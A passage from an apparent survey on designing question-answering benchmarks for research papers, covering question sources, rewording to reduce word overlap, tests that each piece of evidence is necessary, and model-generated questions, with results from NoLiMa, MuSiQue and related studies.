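These results are consistent with the idea that writers who know a paper use more of its vocabulary. They don't prove it, because longer questions give a keyword search more words to match, regardless of who writes them.

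### The dispute over realistic questions

Many benchmark designers prefer questions from people who want to know the answer. Dasigi and colleagues argue that questions from writers who already know the answer can have biases that would not occur in real use. Baumgärtner and colleagues similarly object that hired annotators may ask things nobody would naturally ask. These are serious objections to writing questions like B on purpose if a benchmark is supposed to predict how useful a model will be to readers.

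The evidence on what readers ask is mixed, but lookups and simple requests are common. *Talk to Papers* (2020) logged 3,137 queries to a system for searching NLP papers. The most common type of query was about objectives or the meaning of terms, such as what an LSTM is. The system itself suggested about half of the queries, so the log partly reflects what its designers offered.

*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket et al., 2026) studied over 200,000 queries to two research assistants from the Allen Institute for AI. Short keyword queries and broad topic exploration were the most common, and experienced users still often used keyword queries. People also asked the tools to compare methods, find research gaps and interpret their own results. Most of these queries were about the literature in general, so they don't show what people would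 ask about a paper they had open.

The think-aloud study for QASA comes closer to that situation and suggests the opposite. Lee and colleagues judged that 67% of the questions their ten readers thought of required reasoning beyond finding the relevant text. The sample is small, though, and people who know researchers are recording their questions may try to ask clever ones.

Even the most naturally collected questions also lose some realism when they go into a benchmark. *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021), a survey of question-answering datasets, separates information-seeking questions from probing ones, which test a reader, but notes that the difference becomes much smaller once a question is paired with a single document that probably contains the answer. QASPER's question writers, for instance, had to ask things that the paper was likely to answer, a restriction ordinary readers don't have.

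A benchmark of real needs and a test of synthesis need different mixes of questions. Suppose that one natural question in five needs synthesis. A representative sample of 500 questions would contain 100 of them, and the score of a model that got half of those right would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points. That is too imprecise to distinguish most competing models. A designer who wants a precise measure has to include more synthesis questions than readers would ask, and the average score then no longer represents ordinary use. It makes sense to build two separate benchmarks, or at least to report two scores. A team choosing an assistant that will mostly look up experimental settings should give more weight to the score on the representative sample, while a team that wants to check published claims should look at the synthesis score.

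A realistic question can also need synthesis. Question B does, and someone deciding whether to adopt the reranker should ask it. A designer can keep some realism by collecting natural questions first and selecting the ones that need synthesis. *SciMRC* (2023) followed a looser version of this approach. It gathered 780 questions from experts and students through a questionnaire, sorted them into 28 categories and gave them to the writers as a reference.

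### What speaks for each source

People who have read only the abstract are the best question writers for testing whether a model can answer the first questions that people have about a paper. They can write questions quickly because they have so little to read, and their wording reveals little about the passage that contains the answer. QASPER's workers earned $25 an hour on average, and most of the effort went into answering the questions, which took twice as many people as writing them. For a test of synthesis, much of that effort would be wasted on questions that turn out to require only looking up a passage.

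Readers of the full paper are the most practical source if the designer needs questions of a particular kind, because they can follow detailed instructions. QASA paid a question writer about $28 per paper and an answerer $63, or roughly $6 per question at 15 questions per paper. Even at that price, Lee and colleagues later classified 244 of the 1,798 questions as unanswerable from the paper. A designer who spent the same money on three or four demanding questions per paper could pay over $20 for each.

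Authors know their paper best, including conclusions they never wrote down, so they are well placed to write questions like question B. But their time is hard to get, they are the writers most likely to repeat their own terminology, and they may answer from knowledge that isn't in the paper. Baumgärtner and colleagues examined 80 low-scoring model answers to PeerQA questions and found that in 12.5% of cases the marked evidence did not support the authors' answer.

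Reviewers have already read the papers and asked questions about them, so the designer doesn't have to pay anyone to do this. They are also the closest match to the sceptical reader whom a synthesis benchmark should imitate. Finding experts to answer the questions is harder. Volunteers answered fewer than 5% of PeerQA's 12,546 questions. *RPC-Bench* avoids this shortage by rewriting the authors' public replies, but checking its 15,700 validation and test questions took five to six minutes each, or at least 1,300 hours in total. Public reviews also come mainly from machine learning, so a benchmark for medicine or history would need another source.

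Language models write questions very cheaply, as they did for ResearchQA, and the questions look convincing. For *SPIQA* (2024), annotators saw a mix of questions by people and by a Gemini model, and 85% of the time they were unsure which was which. This result reflects the questions' style, not their depth, and models asked shallower questions than reviewers did in Sharma and colleagues' comparison. A model's drafts therefore need the same independent check of evidence and reasoning as a person's, and that check accounts for most of the cost.

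The best starting point for a synthesis benchmark is probably the 11,967 unanswered reviewers' questions that Baumgärtner and colleagues released with PeerQA. An expert could pick out the questions that the submitted version of the paper answers only by implication, and work out each answer without consulting the published version. Even at an hour per question, 200 questions would take one person about five weeks of full-time work.

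## Wording questions so that shared terms do not reveal the answer

Whoever writes the questions, an editor can reword them to share fewer terms with the passages that answer them. This reliably weakens keyword retrieval. In long texts, it also makes the right passage much harder for many language models to find, though less so for the best recent ones. But rewording only changes how a reader finds the passage, so a question that one sentence answers can still be answered from that sentence alone.

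### NoLiMa and the opera house in Dresden

The best evidence on how much models rely on shared words comes from *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025), a needle test that contains no research papers. The question shares no useful word with the sentence planted in the text, so the model has to link them by association. For example, one planted sentence says that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version of the question is who has been to the state of Saxony, which also requires knowing that Dresden is in Saxony.

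Word overlap between the question and the relevant text, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 0.07 in NoLiMa, compared with about 0.9 in the original needle test. The surrounding text, made of snippets from openly licensed books, needed cleaning because a stray mention of a German city could mislead a model or give it a second valid answer. Modarressi and colleagues searched the books for words close in meaning to the key words of the questions. They also had a language model read the text in pieces and flag anything that could pass for an answer, then checked the flagged passages by hand. They drew the characters' names at random so that a model couldn't guess the answer without reading. They used 58 pairs of questions and planted sentences, 26 positions and five texts, for a total of 7,540 tests per model at each context length.

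All 13 models advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. These are the scores of five of them, in percent:

| Model | Up to 1,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 95.7 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 59.5 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 75.4 | 63.9 | 55.5 | 48.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 77.6 | 61.7 | 45.7 | 29.8 |
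| GPT-4o mini | 84.9 | 44.1 | 32.6 | 20.6 | 13.7 |

At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models fell below half their scores on short texts. The high scores in the first column show that the models mostly knew the associations, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the decline. A typical paper is about 12,000 tokens long, between the 8,000 and 16,000 columns, where even GPT-4o scored 10 to 18 points lower than on short texts.

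Modarressi and colleagues then tested direct questions that shared words with the evidence, such as who lives next to the Semper Opera House. Llama 3.3 70B answered almost all of them correctly, even at 32,000 tokens. They also kept the indirect questions but listed four names to choose from. The model still had to make the association, but the correct name now matched a word in the planted sentence, and scores rose considerably. Multiple-choice options can therefore undo the effect of rewording a question, because one of them usually repeats something from the evidence.

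Words shared with the question can also point a model to the wrong passage. Another variant added an irrelevant sentence about a newspaper article on Dresden to the text. With this sentence added, GPT-4o kept at least 85% of its short-text score only in texts of up to 1,000 tokens, down from 8,000.

Modarressi and colleagues conclude that attention is worse at picking out the relevant information in a long text when that information shares no words with the question. Letting a model reason before answering helped but did not solve the problem. On the ten hardest pairs, the score of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from 99.9% on short texts to 31.1% at 32,000 tokens.

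In *Tagging-Augmented Generation*, Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025) recovered a little of the loss by marking passages with category labels and explaining the labels in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score at 32,000 tokens rose from 45.6% to 52.4%, or to 49.9% with only the explanations. But they based the labels on NoLiMa's own keywords, which someone labelling an ordinary paper wouldn't have.

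### Newer models on the same test

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, ran part of NoLiMa on newer models with texts of up to a million characters, or roughly 250,000 tokens. Their planted sentences said that a character was vegan or lactose intolerant. For the vegan, the easier question asked who cannot eat fish-based meals. The harder one asked who cannot eat brandade, which also requires knowing that brandade contains fish. The table shows how many of 16 tests each model passed when it only had to give a name:

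| Model | Harder question, 50,000 characters | Harder question, 200,000 | Harder question, 700,000 | Easier question, 700,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

At fifty thousand characters, about the length of the invented paper, all four models nearly always found the sentence. Rewording questions about a single paper is therefore unlikely to make them much harder for a strong model. Weaker models still struggle. At the same length, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B passed 8 and 5 of the 16 harder tests, respectively.

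Banerjee and colleagues also asked the models to cite the lines that supported their answers, to check that correct names weren't lucky guesses. At a million characters, Gemini 3 Flash gave the right name and line in 15 of the 16 harder tests, and GPT-5 did so in 13. Part of the difficulty was having to answer at once, since telling models to reason briefly before they answered and cited raised accuracy on the harder questions by an average of 12 points.

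These results come from far fewer tests than the original ones. There are 16, so each is worth about 6 points, and they use only two facts, each worded in two ways. The results show that the best models can now follow some indirect associations through very long texts, but not that NoLiMa as a whole has become easy.

Small models still perform much worse when the context is long. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B scored 30.6% at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000. The best of the remedies it compares raised the 32,000-token score to only 8.3%.

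Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026), in *UNREAL*, found a larger improvement by selecting passages first. Nemotron-3-Nano answered 1.0% of questions correctly when it read the whole text at 128,000 tokens. They then cut the text into passages of about 140 tokens, ranked these by comparing the model's internal representations of the question and each passage, and gave the model only the top-ranked ones. Its score rose to 24.8%. Accuracy also fell less with more conventional searches than with reading the whole text as the texts grew longer. A search by meaning may still find a sentence that a model overlooks in a long text, although the model here still answered about three-quarters of the questions incorrectly.

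### Rewording questions about papers

The simplest technique is to replace a distinctive term with a description of what it refers to. Question A asks what accuracy the reranker reaches. An editor could change it to "How often does the software get things right once the new sorting step is in place?" The question then no longer contains "reranker" or "accuracy", the two words that gave the abstract a keyword score of 0.73. SciDQA's placeholders for citation markers serve the same purpose.

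But the reworded question is still a lookup, because a model that interprets it correctly can copy 75.3 from the abstract. Matching "get things right" to accuracy takes some interpretation, but LongForge doesn't count rewording as a step, so the reasoning depth would still be 1.

Asking about implications seems more promising, because authors don't always spell them out. "Does the reported improvement come from the reranker itself?" is a looser version of question B, and a proper answer requires the comparison at equal training data. However, a model could answer "Is the reranker worth adding?", which also sounds like a question about implications, by saying yes and quoting the 4.1-point gain from the abstract. As with "why" questions, one sentence from the paper is enough to answer if the authors discuss the implication themselves.

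In *Document-as-Image Representations Fall Short for Scientific Retrieval*, Khalighinejad, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2026) combined both techniques in one prompt when building arXivDoc, a benchmark in which a search system has to find the one paper among 8,210 that answers a query. They told GPT-5.2 to write queries that require expert reasoning about implications, trends, limitations or constraints, and to "minimize lexical overlap with the input text by avoiding distinctive phrases or terminology".

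The instruction was not enough, because when Khalighinejad and colleagues ran BM25 on the resulting queries, it ranked the right paper in the top five for roughly 40% of them. They discarded those queries. A designer who uses a similar prompt should therefore also run a keyword search on the finished questions. For questions about a single paper, the equivalent check is whether the search ranks the marked evidence near the top.

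The surviving queries also show that requiring "reasoning" guarantees little. One query is about why ultraviolet measurements of star formation in the nearby universe are often higher than other estimates. Like every query in arXivDoc, it rests on a single passage, table or figure, even though it reads like an expert's question. Khalighinejad and colleagues designed the queries this way because they wanted to test the search for papers, not reasoning within them.

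### Searches that go by meaning

Filtering with BM25 removes only the questions that BM25 can answer. On arXivDoc's text queries, the best embedding model still scored 0.87. A query scores 1 if the right paper comes first, 0.63 if it comes second and 0 if it isn't in the top ten, so the model must have ranked the right paper first for well over half of the queries. The comparison may be somewhat biased toward embeddings, because human reviewers had rewritten or removed queries that did not clearly point to one paper.

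Indirect associations are harder for embeddings than paraphrases are. Banerjee and colleagues measured how many lines an embedding search must return to include the planted evidence for every question. In a text of 50,000 characters and 297 lines, it took 4 lines for the easier questions and 42 for the harder ones. Those 42 lines amount to only about 10,000 characters, which a language model can read easily. Most questions would have needed fewer lines, since 42 is the worst case.

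A description can make the target easier to find than its name does. In another test, Banerjee and colleagues adapted 50 QASPER questions so that a search system had to find the evidence among about 280 papers. When the question identified the paper by an author's surname or by two or three words of its title, an embedding search returned all the evidence in its top ten results 48% of the time. When the question instead used a short description of the paper's subject, written by GPT-5, the search did so 60% of the time. The sample is small, but the difference is plausible because a surname gives no information about a paper's content, whereas "the cross-lingual zero-shot translation paper" resembles many of that paper's paragraphs. Replacing "reranker" with "the component that puts search results into a better order" could help an embedding search in the same way. A model that runs its own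 searches can also try other terms until one matches.

### Terms without a fair synonym, and questions without a single answer

Many technical terms have no exact synonym. In everyday English, "precision" is close to "accuracy", but in machine learning, accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, while precision is the share of the items a system selected that belong there. An editor who swaps one for the other may write a question that the paper doesn't answer. An editor can replace a coined name only with a description, and if the description is specific enough to make the question fair, a model can usually identify the name from it.

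Even arXivDoc's queries keep much of their terminology. One asks for the steps that turn separate collections of text in two languages into "mapped cross-lingual word embeddings (CLWEs)". A searcher needs such terms to tell one paper from thousands of others. A question about a paper already in the model's context can omit some of them, but it must still make clear which of the paper's results it is about.

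Removing too many terms makes a question ambiguous. "How well does the new approach work?" shares almost no words with the invented paper, but 75.3 percent, 4.1 points and 0.7 points are all defensible answers. If the reference answer is 75.3 percent, a model that makes the fairer comparison and answers 0.7 points gets no credit, so a low score on questions like this reflects the editor's wording more than the model's ability.

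Khalighinejad and colleagues describe a conflict between making a query sound natural, making it understandable without the paper at hand, and giving it one correct target. GPT-5.2 rejected 236 of their 761 text queries because they still depended on their source, and human reviewers reduced the remaining 525 to 229. The reviewers also removed queries for other reasons, such as a false premise, so not all of these losses were due to ambiguity. Even so, a designer who wants 200 reworded questions will probably need to start with several times as many.

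A second person can check for ambiguity by answering the reworded question from the full paper without seeing the reference answer. If they give a different answer and can defend it, the editor should restore whichever term removes the ambiguity, even if a keyword search can then use it to find the answer.

### When the link is outside the paper

NoLiMa's questions avoid shared words by relying on facts that aren't in the text. The same method works on papers. MS MARCO is a dataset built from real Bing searches, so if the invented paper names it as the training data, one could ask whether the training queries had been typed by people into a Microsoft search engine. A model that doesn't know where MS MARCO comes from will fail even if it has read the whole paper, while one that does know needs only a single sentence from it. The question tests background knowledge and the ability to find that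 sentence, but it still doesn't test synthesis.

NoLiMa used short texts to check whether models had the background knowledge needed to link a question to its evidence. With academic papers, the run on marked evidence serves the same purpose, because a model that fails when given the right sentence probably lacks that knowledge. An editor can also state the linking fact in the question or use only links that the paper explains.

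Supplying the linking fact in the text can introduce another source of error, because models may answer from prior knowledge instead. Banerjee and colleagues added a second sentence that supplied the missing fact, for instance that brandade is made with salted cod. In another version the second sentence was false, such as one claiming that falafel contains minced lamb. The models were told to answer only from the text, and they gave the expected answer 76.2% of the time with true facts and 69.2% with false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by about 16 points. The comparison is imperfect because the foods differed between the versions, but it suggests that prior knowledge overrides the text in some models. A paper that reports a surprising result could cause the same kind of error, and in that case the error would be worth detecting.

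### What rewording can force

Rewording a question can force a model to recognize a passage by its meaning, which is hard for weak models or with very long inputs. To measure the effect, a designer can ask each question in two versions, one in the paper's own terms and one reworded, and compare the scores. If a second person has confirmed that both versions have the same answer, a lower score on the reworded version shows how much the model depended on shared words.

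Careful wording can also keep a multi-step question from losing steps. "How much of the gain remains when both systems have 40,000 training examples?" has the same answer as question B, but the number shows which row of the appendix table to look at. The model no longer has to find the size of the reranker's training set, so the depth falls from 3 to 2. The phrase "equal training data" is just as clear and does not reveal the number.

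If one passage states the answer, rewording the question cannot make a reader combine that passage with another. But Question B would still require a subtraction even if it used only the paper's own vocabulary. An editor should therefore work on the wording last, after someone has confirmed that no single passage contains the answer.

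## Making every piece of evidence necessary

Writers intend a multi-hop question to require two or more separate pieces of evidence, but one passage can be enough if the rest of the text makes part of the question unnecessary. One question in HotpotQA, a benchmark of about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. The writer expected readers to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that bonobos were formerly called pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question describes an animal, so a reader can find the former name there without knowing which animal the reserve protects.

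A question about a paper can seem to need more evidence than it does. "On which dataset did the authors train their most accurate system?" seems to require comparing systems, but if the authors trained all of them on one dataset, the sentence that names that dataset is enough to answer the question.

### How single paragraphs answered two-paragraph questions

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested HotpotQA with a model that could not combine paragraphs. Each question comes with the two paragraphs its writer had used and eight others with similar wording. The model read each paragraph separately, proposed an answer from it and estimated whether it contained an answer. The final answer came from the paragraph rated most likely to contain one. The model reached an F1 of 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the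 public leaderboard at the time.

People could do it too. On 200 questions in which one paragraph leads to the other, readers with all ten paragraphs scored 87.4. A different group, who did not get the paragraph with the linking fact, still scored 82.1. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 such questions by what made them answerable:

| What the question needs | Share |
|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% |
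| One paragraph, because the others contain no plausible alternative | 35% |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is redundant | 26% |
| One paragraph, because the question only ever had one step | 8% |

The remaining 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. The bonobo question lacks plausible alternatives, and might need both paragraphs if the text described several animals. Adding text would not fix a redundant question, such as one that asks who founded a certain company and adds that the founder was known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company had only one founder, so its name is enough to identify the founder.

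Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored each sentence without seeing the others. The sentence it ranked first contained the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. Words shared by the question and the answer sentence explain some of this. For example, one question asks for the city where a family's hotel company has its head office, and the sentence that names Delhi also contains "hotel company" and "head office". The 57.2% probably somewhat overestimates the share of questions that one sentence can answer, because some sentences contain several plausible answers.

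The models in both studies had no way to combine passages, so the questions they answered correctly did not require it. The result holds even though the models were weak by current standards.

### MuSiQue and the removal of skippable steps

In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) tried to build a benchmark on which models would gain nothing by skipping steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes all k steps of a question with probability at most pᵏ. If it can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability r, that probability stays the same however many steps there are. With p at 0.9 and four steps, working through every step succeeds at most 66% of the time, so a model with an r of 0.7 does better by skipping. Adding steps therefore makes the shortcut more attractive unless the designer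 also lowers r.

To make questions that need every piece of evidence, Trivedi and colleagues took single-step questions from five existing datasets and paired them when the answer to one appeared in the other. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, so it can be paired with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" to make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The answer to the combined question is Hifikepunye Pohamba.

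They then blanked out the linking name and gave two trained models a question like "Who succeeded ___?", along with the right paragraph and nine similar ones. If the models could still find the answer, the link was unnecessary and the pair was unusable. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed. A similar filter removed first questions that models could answer without any text. Crowd workers turned the remaining chains, which had two to four steps, into about 25,000 naturally worded questions, each with 20 paragraphs.

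A model that read only one paragraph scored an F1 of 64.8 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. To see which design choices mattered, Trivedi and colleagues also built versions of the benchmark without them:

| Version of MuSiQue | Model that reads one paragraph | Model that reads all paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Final version | 32.0 | 42.3 |
| Without the filter for skippable steps | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| With a random split into training and test questions | 85.1 | 87.3 |

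Reading the other 19 paragraphs raised scores by only 1.4 points without the filter, compared with 10.3 points with it. The comparison is not exact, because a language model rather than people worded the questions in the unfiltered version. The last row shows that a random split did more harm than omitting the filter. It let single-step questions, answers and paragraphs from the training set reappear in the test set, so models could rely on what they had memorized.

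MuSiQue also has a stricter version, in which every question has an unanswerable twin. To make the twin, Trivedi and colleagues chose one step and built a set of paragraphs that did not contain its answer. A model earns points only if it identifies which twin is answerable and answers it correctly. The one-paragraph model's score on the test set fell from 35.7 to 2.3, because a model that never needed the missing step can't detect that it is missing.

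### The necessity test

The same idea gives a test that a designer can apply to any question about a paper. Let D be the full paper and E₁ to Eₙ the pieces of evidence. A question passes if it meets two conditions:

- The answer follows from E₁ to Eₙ together.
- For every i, the answer does not follow from D without Eᵢ.

The second condition applies to the whole paper, not just to the marked evidence, because a reader who is missing one passage may find the same fact in another. Each piece of evidence must therefore include every passage that states the fact. If the abstract, the results and the conclusion all give the reranker's accuracy, any one of them is enough to supply it, so the three count as one piece.

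Question B asks how much of the reranker's gain remains with equal training data, and it has three pieces of evidence:

| Piece removed | What a reader can still work out |
|---|---|
| Size of the reranker's training set (method section) | 6.3, 4.1, 0.7 or 0.2 points, depending on which row of the table the reader picks |
| Reranker's accuracy (abstract and every repetition) | The baseline's 74.6, but there is nothing to subtract it from |
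| Baseline's accuracy at each size (appendix table) | 4.1 points, the unequal comparison from the abstract |

Question B passes because each removal makes the correct answer impossible to derive. It would wrongly fail if an auditor deleted only the abstract, because a model could still take 75.3 from the conclusion and answer 0.7, making the abstract look unnecessary. Searching the paper for "75.3" finds exact repetitions but can miss other ways to get the figure. For example, if the introduction said that the reranker improves on the baseline's 71.2 by 4.1 points, a reader could add the two numbers to get 75.3.

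A correct answer after a deletion can also be luck. Without the method section, a reader who picks a row at random gets 0.7 one time in four. Lucky guesses are less of a problem if the model can reply that the paper does not give enough information, and if each run is repeated.

### What current models do when evidence is missing

*REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the check with current models. It distinguishes between evidence that the answer logically needs and evidence that a model needs in practice. A question can pass the logical test and still be useless for testing a particular model if that model remembers the answer or can reach it another way.

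To measure the practical kind, they removed one piece of evidence at a time from questions that a model had answered correctly. For each question they calculated

removals after which the model fails / removals tried

and averaged the result over the questions. If a model answers question B correctly, fails without the method section or the table, and succeeds without the abstract because the conclusion repeats it, the question scores 2/3. The table shows averages for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, in percent:

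| Benchmark | Correct with full text | Correct with one piece removed | Removals that cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 74.5 | 17.0 |
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 69.7 | 16.6 |

Removing a similar amount of irrelevant text left accuracy almost unchanged, so the failures came from losing the evidence, not from damage to the text. MuSiQue still does better than the other two, but correct answers to its questions stayed correct after nearly three-quarters of the evidence removals. Its 2021 filter guaranteed only that models from that year could not skip a step.

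Memory probably explains much of this, since all three benchmarks use Wikipedia, but Tao and colleagues did not measure its effect separately. They rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with invented names, rewritten evidence and added text that leads to wrong answers. The share of evidence removals that caused failure rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while the models still answered 68.5 to 83.5% of the questions with the full text. In a sample of 73 questions, the new names and rewritten evidence alone raised the failure share from 23.3% to 57.9%. Some of that increase may come from the rewriting, which split some facts into two statements that a reader has to combine.

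These benchmarks use short paragraphs, but Tao and colleagues also ran a cruder test on long documents. They made three copies of each text and removed a randomly placed 20% from each. If every question in *LongBench v2* depended on one irreplaceable passage, about 51% of correct answers would stay correct on all three copies (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), but 75 to 82% did. Lucky guesses on its multiple-choice questions may have contributed, but much of the evidence evidently had substitutes. On Loong, the same cuts lowered the average score by 17 to 22 points. The experiments with selective reading showed that models can answer Loong's questions from a small part of the text, but they seem to need more of the relevant passages than they do on *LongBench v2*.

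There is less direct evidence for questions about research papers. In *AgentHop*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) built 1,011 multiple-choice questions in which a model starts from one computer-science paper and follows citations to one or two others that contain the answer. Three language models screened the 1,651 candidate questions for shortcuts and other faults, removing 502. Seven human auditors later flagged 116 more and discarded 35.

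In Park and colleagues' study, the six leading commercial models answered between 49 and 73% of the final questions correctly without any papers, when guessing would give 25%. If a model can answer a two-paper question without either paper, neither paper is necessary for that model. Park and colleagues report these results for all their questions together, so accuracy on the two-paper questions may be higher or lower.

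### Question patterns for papers

Some kinds of question about papers need several pieces of evidence almost by nature. All the examples in this table are invented:

| Pattern | What the paper contains | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A headline claim checked against a table | The abstract claims that a grammar tool beats the baseline on every low-resource language. In the results table it loses on Welsh and German. The data section lists Welsh as low-resource. | Which language contradicts the main claim in the abstract? | Welsh |
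| A caveat that weakens a conclusion | Students who finished a course with a tutoring app scored 8 points higher than a control group. According to an appendix, a quarter of the app group quit, mostly the weakest students, and nobody quit the control group. | Is the 8-point difference more likely too high or too low, and why? | Too high, because the weakest students left only one of the groups |
| A quantity derived from several sections | The authors collected 2,000 images (data section), got three labels for each (method section) and paid $0.05 per label (appendix). | How much did the labels cost in total? | $300 |
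| An inference from a missing control | A system with a new memory module trained for 20 hours, and the baseline without it for 10. No experiment gives both the same time. | Do the experiments show that the module caused the improvement? | No, the longer training could explain it |

The question about the grammar tool includes German for the same reason that MuSiQue's paragraphs need to contain several plausible answers. If the tool lost only on Welsh, a reader could find the answer in the table and ignore the claim and the data section.

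The question about the tutoring app has only two possible verdicts, so a model that guesses is right half the time. If the question also asks for the reason, the model needs the appendix to answer it. For the question about labelling cost, the writer has to check that the authors don't state the total anywhere in the paper, such as in a paragraph on ethics or funding.

The missing control needs a different test because the writer can't delete an experiment that the paper doesn't include. The writer can instead delete the sentence about training times, which leaves a reader no grounds for suspicion. The writer can also add an invented result for the baseline after 20 hours of training. If the module still comes out ahead, the answer should change. A model that still answers "no" was probably repeating a stock criticism rather than reading the experiments.

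Before settling on a caveat or missing-control question, writers should read the paper's limitations section, because candid authors may state the answer there.

### Letting a model check necessity

Checking every piece by hand takes time, so some designers ask a language model to do it. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) generates questions this way about collections such as company policies, regulations and technical support notes. GPT-5.6 Sol drafts a question and picks quotes to support it. Ordinary software checks that each quote appears word for word in its source, and further prompts check that the question sounds realistic and does not borrow the source's distinctive wording.

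A final prompt tells the model to act as an adversarial grader and check whether the quotes are enough to answer the question, whether each one is needed, and whether the question reveals the answer or its location. For chains, the model also checks whether the question names the intermediate result, as question B would if it mentioned the 40,000 examples. The system discards a draft that still fails a required check after two repairs.

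Another model, Claude Opus 5, tried to answer the finished questions from the quotes with one removed. Removing a quote led to a wrong answer in only 49 to 67% of cases across the five collections. The rate is probably lower for questions with several quotes, because the figures seem to include questions with a single quote, which is necessary by default. On the one collection that allows a comparison, the rate for human annotators' evidence was not much higher than for CoverSynth's (64% against 58%).

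Some of the surplus quotes have explanations other than grader error. The published conditions for accepting a question do not clearly require every quote to be necessary, so the system may have kept quotes that the grader called redundant. The test also gave Claude Opus 5 the remaining quotes directly, and a linking passage can be essential for finding the final quote in a large collection but useless to a reader who already has that quote. However, a reader with the full documents might find the missing fact elsewhere, which this test does not allow for.

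How much text each quote includes can also change whether other evidence seems necessary. Suppose the evidence for question B includes only the table row for 40,000 examples. A reader with that row and the abstract can subtract 74.6 from 75.3 without knowing the size of the reranker's training set, so the method section seems redundant. If the evidence includes the whole table, the reader needs the method section to choose a row.

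A model used to check questions can also approve all of them. In *Automatic Inter-document Multi-hop Scientific QA Generation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated 13,672 questions meant to combine two biomedical papers. A first filter had rejected 693 of the 14,365 candidate pairs, and about 70% of those rejections were because the link between the papers was inappropriate or unnecessary. A later check of finished questions, which also covered whether both papers were needed, rejected none. The first filter may have caught every bad pair, but the later check gives no reason to believe it did, since it rejected nothing.

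Asking a model whether each quote is necessary is a cheap way to discard obvious failures. A more reliable test for the remaining questions is to delete each piece of evidence in turn and check whether the model can still answer correctly. A benchmark of 200 questions with three pieces of evidence each needs 200 runs with the full paper and 600 with one piece missing, which costs little compared with paying expert writers.

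### Whether chained lookups are only repeated matching

A question may pass the necessity test and still require only repeated text matching. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" needs two passages, but a model can match once to find Sam Nujoma and again to find his successor.

MuSiQue's results support this. One system that Trivedi and colleagues tested split each question into single steps and passed them one by one to a model trained only on single-step questions. It scored 49.8 on the validation questions and 49.0 on the test questions. The best system that answered in one go scored 47.3 and 52.3, so repeated lookup was about as good. Supplying the correct steps raised the first system's score by 9.4 points, which suggests that some of the difficulty lay in deciding what to look up.

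In *Lit3R*, Ise, Kumagai and colleagues (2026) built a system for *LitTraceQA* in which GPT-5.4 breaks each question into up to four searches, inspects the results and searches again for whatever is missing, for up to three rounds. For questions that need several papers, the system put 64.7% of the right papers among the top 50 candidates. Adding papers similar to those already found raised the figure to 94.0%.

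On the 71 test questions, the full system answered every multiple-choice question correctly but filled in only 30.9% of table cells correctly on average. Ise and colleagues did not investigate why, and the cause could as easily be poor extraction of figures from the papers as poor reasoning. Still, the perfect multiple-choice score suggests that a system that searches in rounds and reads what it finds may be able to answer questions spanning several papers.

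Many multi-hop questions do not require synthesis. MuSiQue, for example, is designed so that the answer to a composed question is the answer to its last step, and one of the paragraphs states that answer.

If every piece of evidence is necessary, a reader can't answer the question without all of it, but that doesn't determine what the reader has to do with the evidence. A synthesis question therefore also needs a final step that is not a lookup, as in the instructions for writers based on reasoning depth.

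Question B requires three lookups and a subtraction, but the reader also has to see that the 4.1 points in the abstract are the answer to a different question. The phrase "equal training data" is a hint. The looser version of question B, about whether the improvement comes from the reranker itself, leaves out that hint but is harder to score.

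## Generating questions from the structure of many papers

Some designers have software compute both the questions and the answers, which avoids paying expert writers and arguing over what counts as a correct answer. The software needs facts that appear in the same form in every paper, such as its authors and the papers it cites. A computed answer is exact and can depend on dozens of documents, but a model may be able to produce it without understanding anything the papers report.

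### SciTrek's database and queries

Li, Gurung and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Cited Most?*, built SciTrek, the benchmark that strongly influenced LURCH's results for deep questions. They started with two well-cited papers in each of eight subjects, from biology to finance, and followed citations outwards until they had 662 articles. They then joined whole articles end to end into 2,612 collections, each roughly 64,000, 128,000, 512,000 or a million tokens long.

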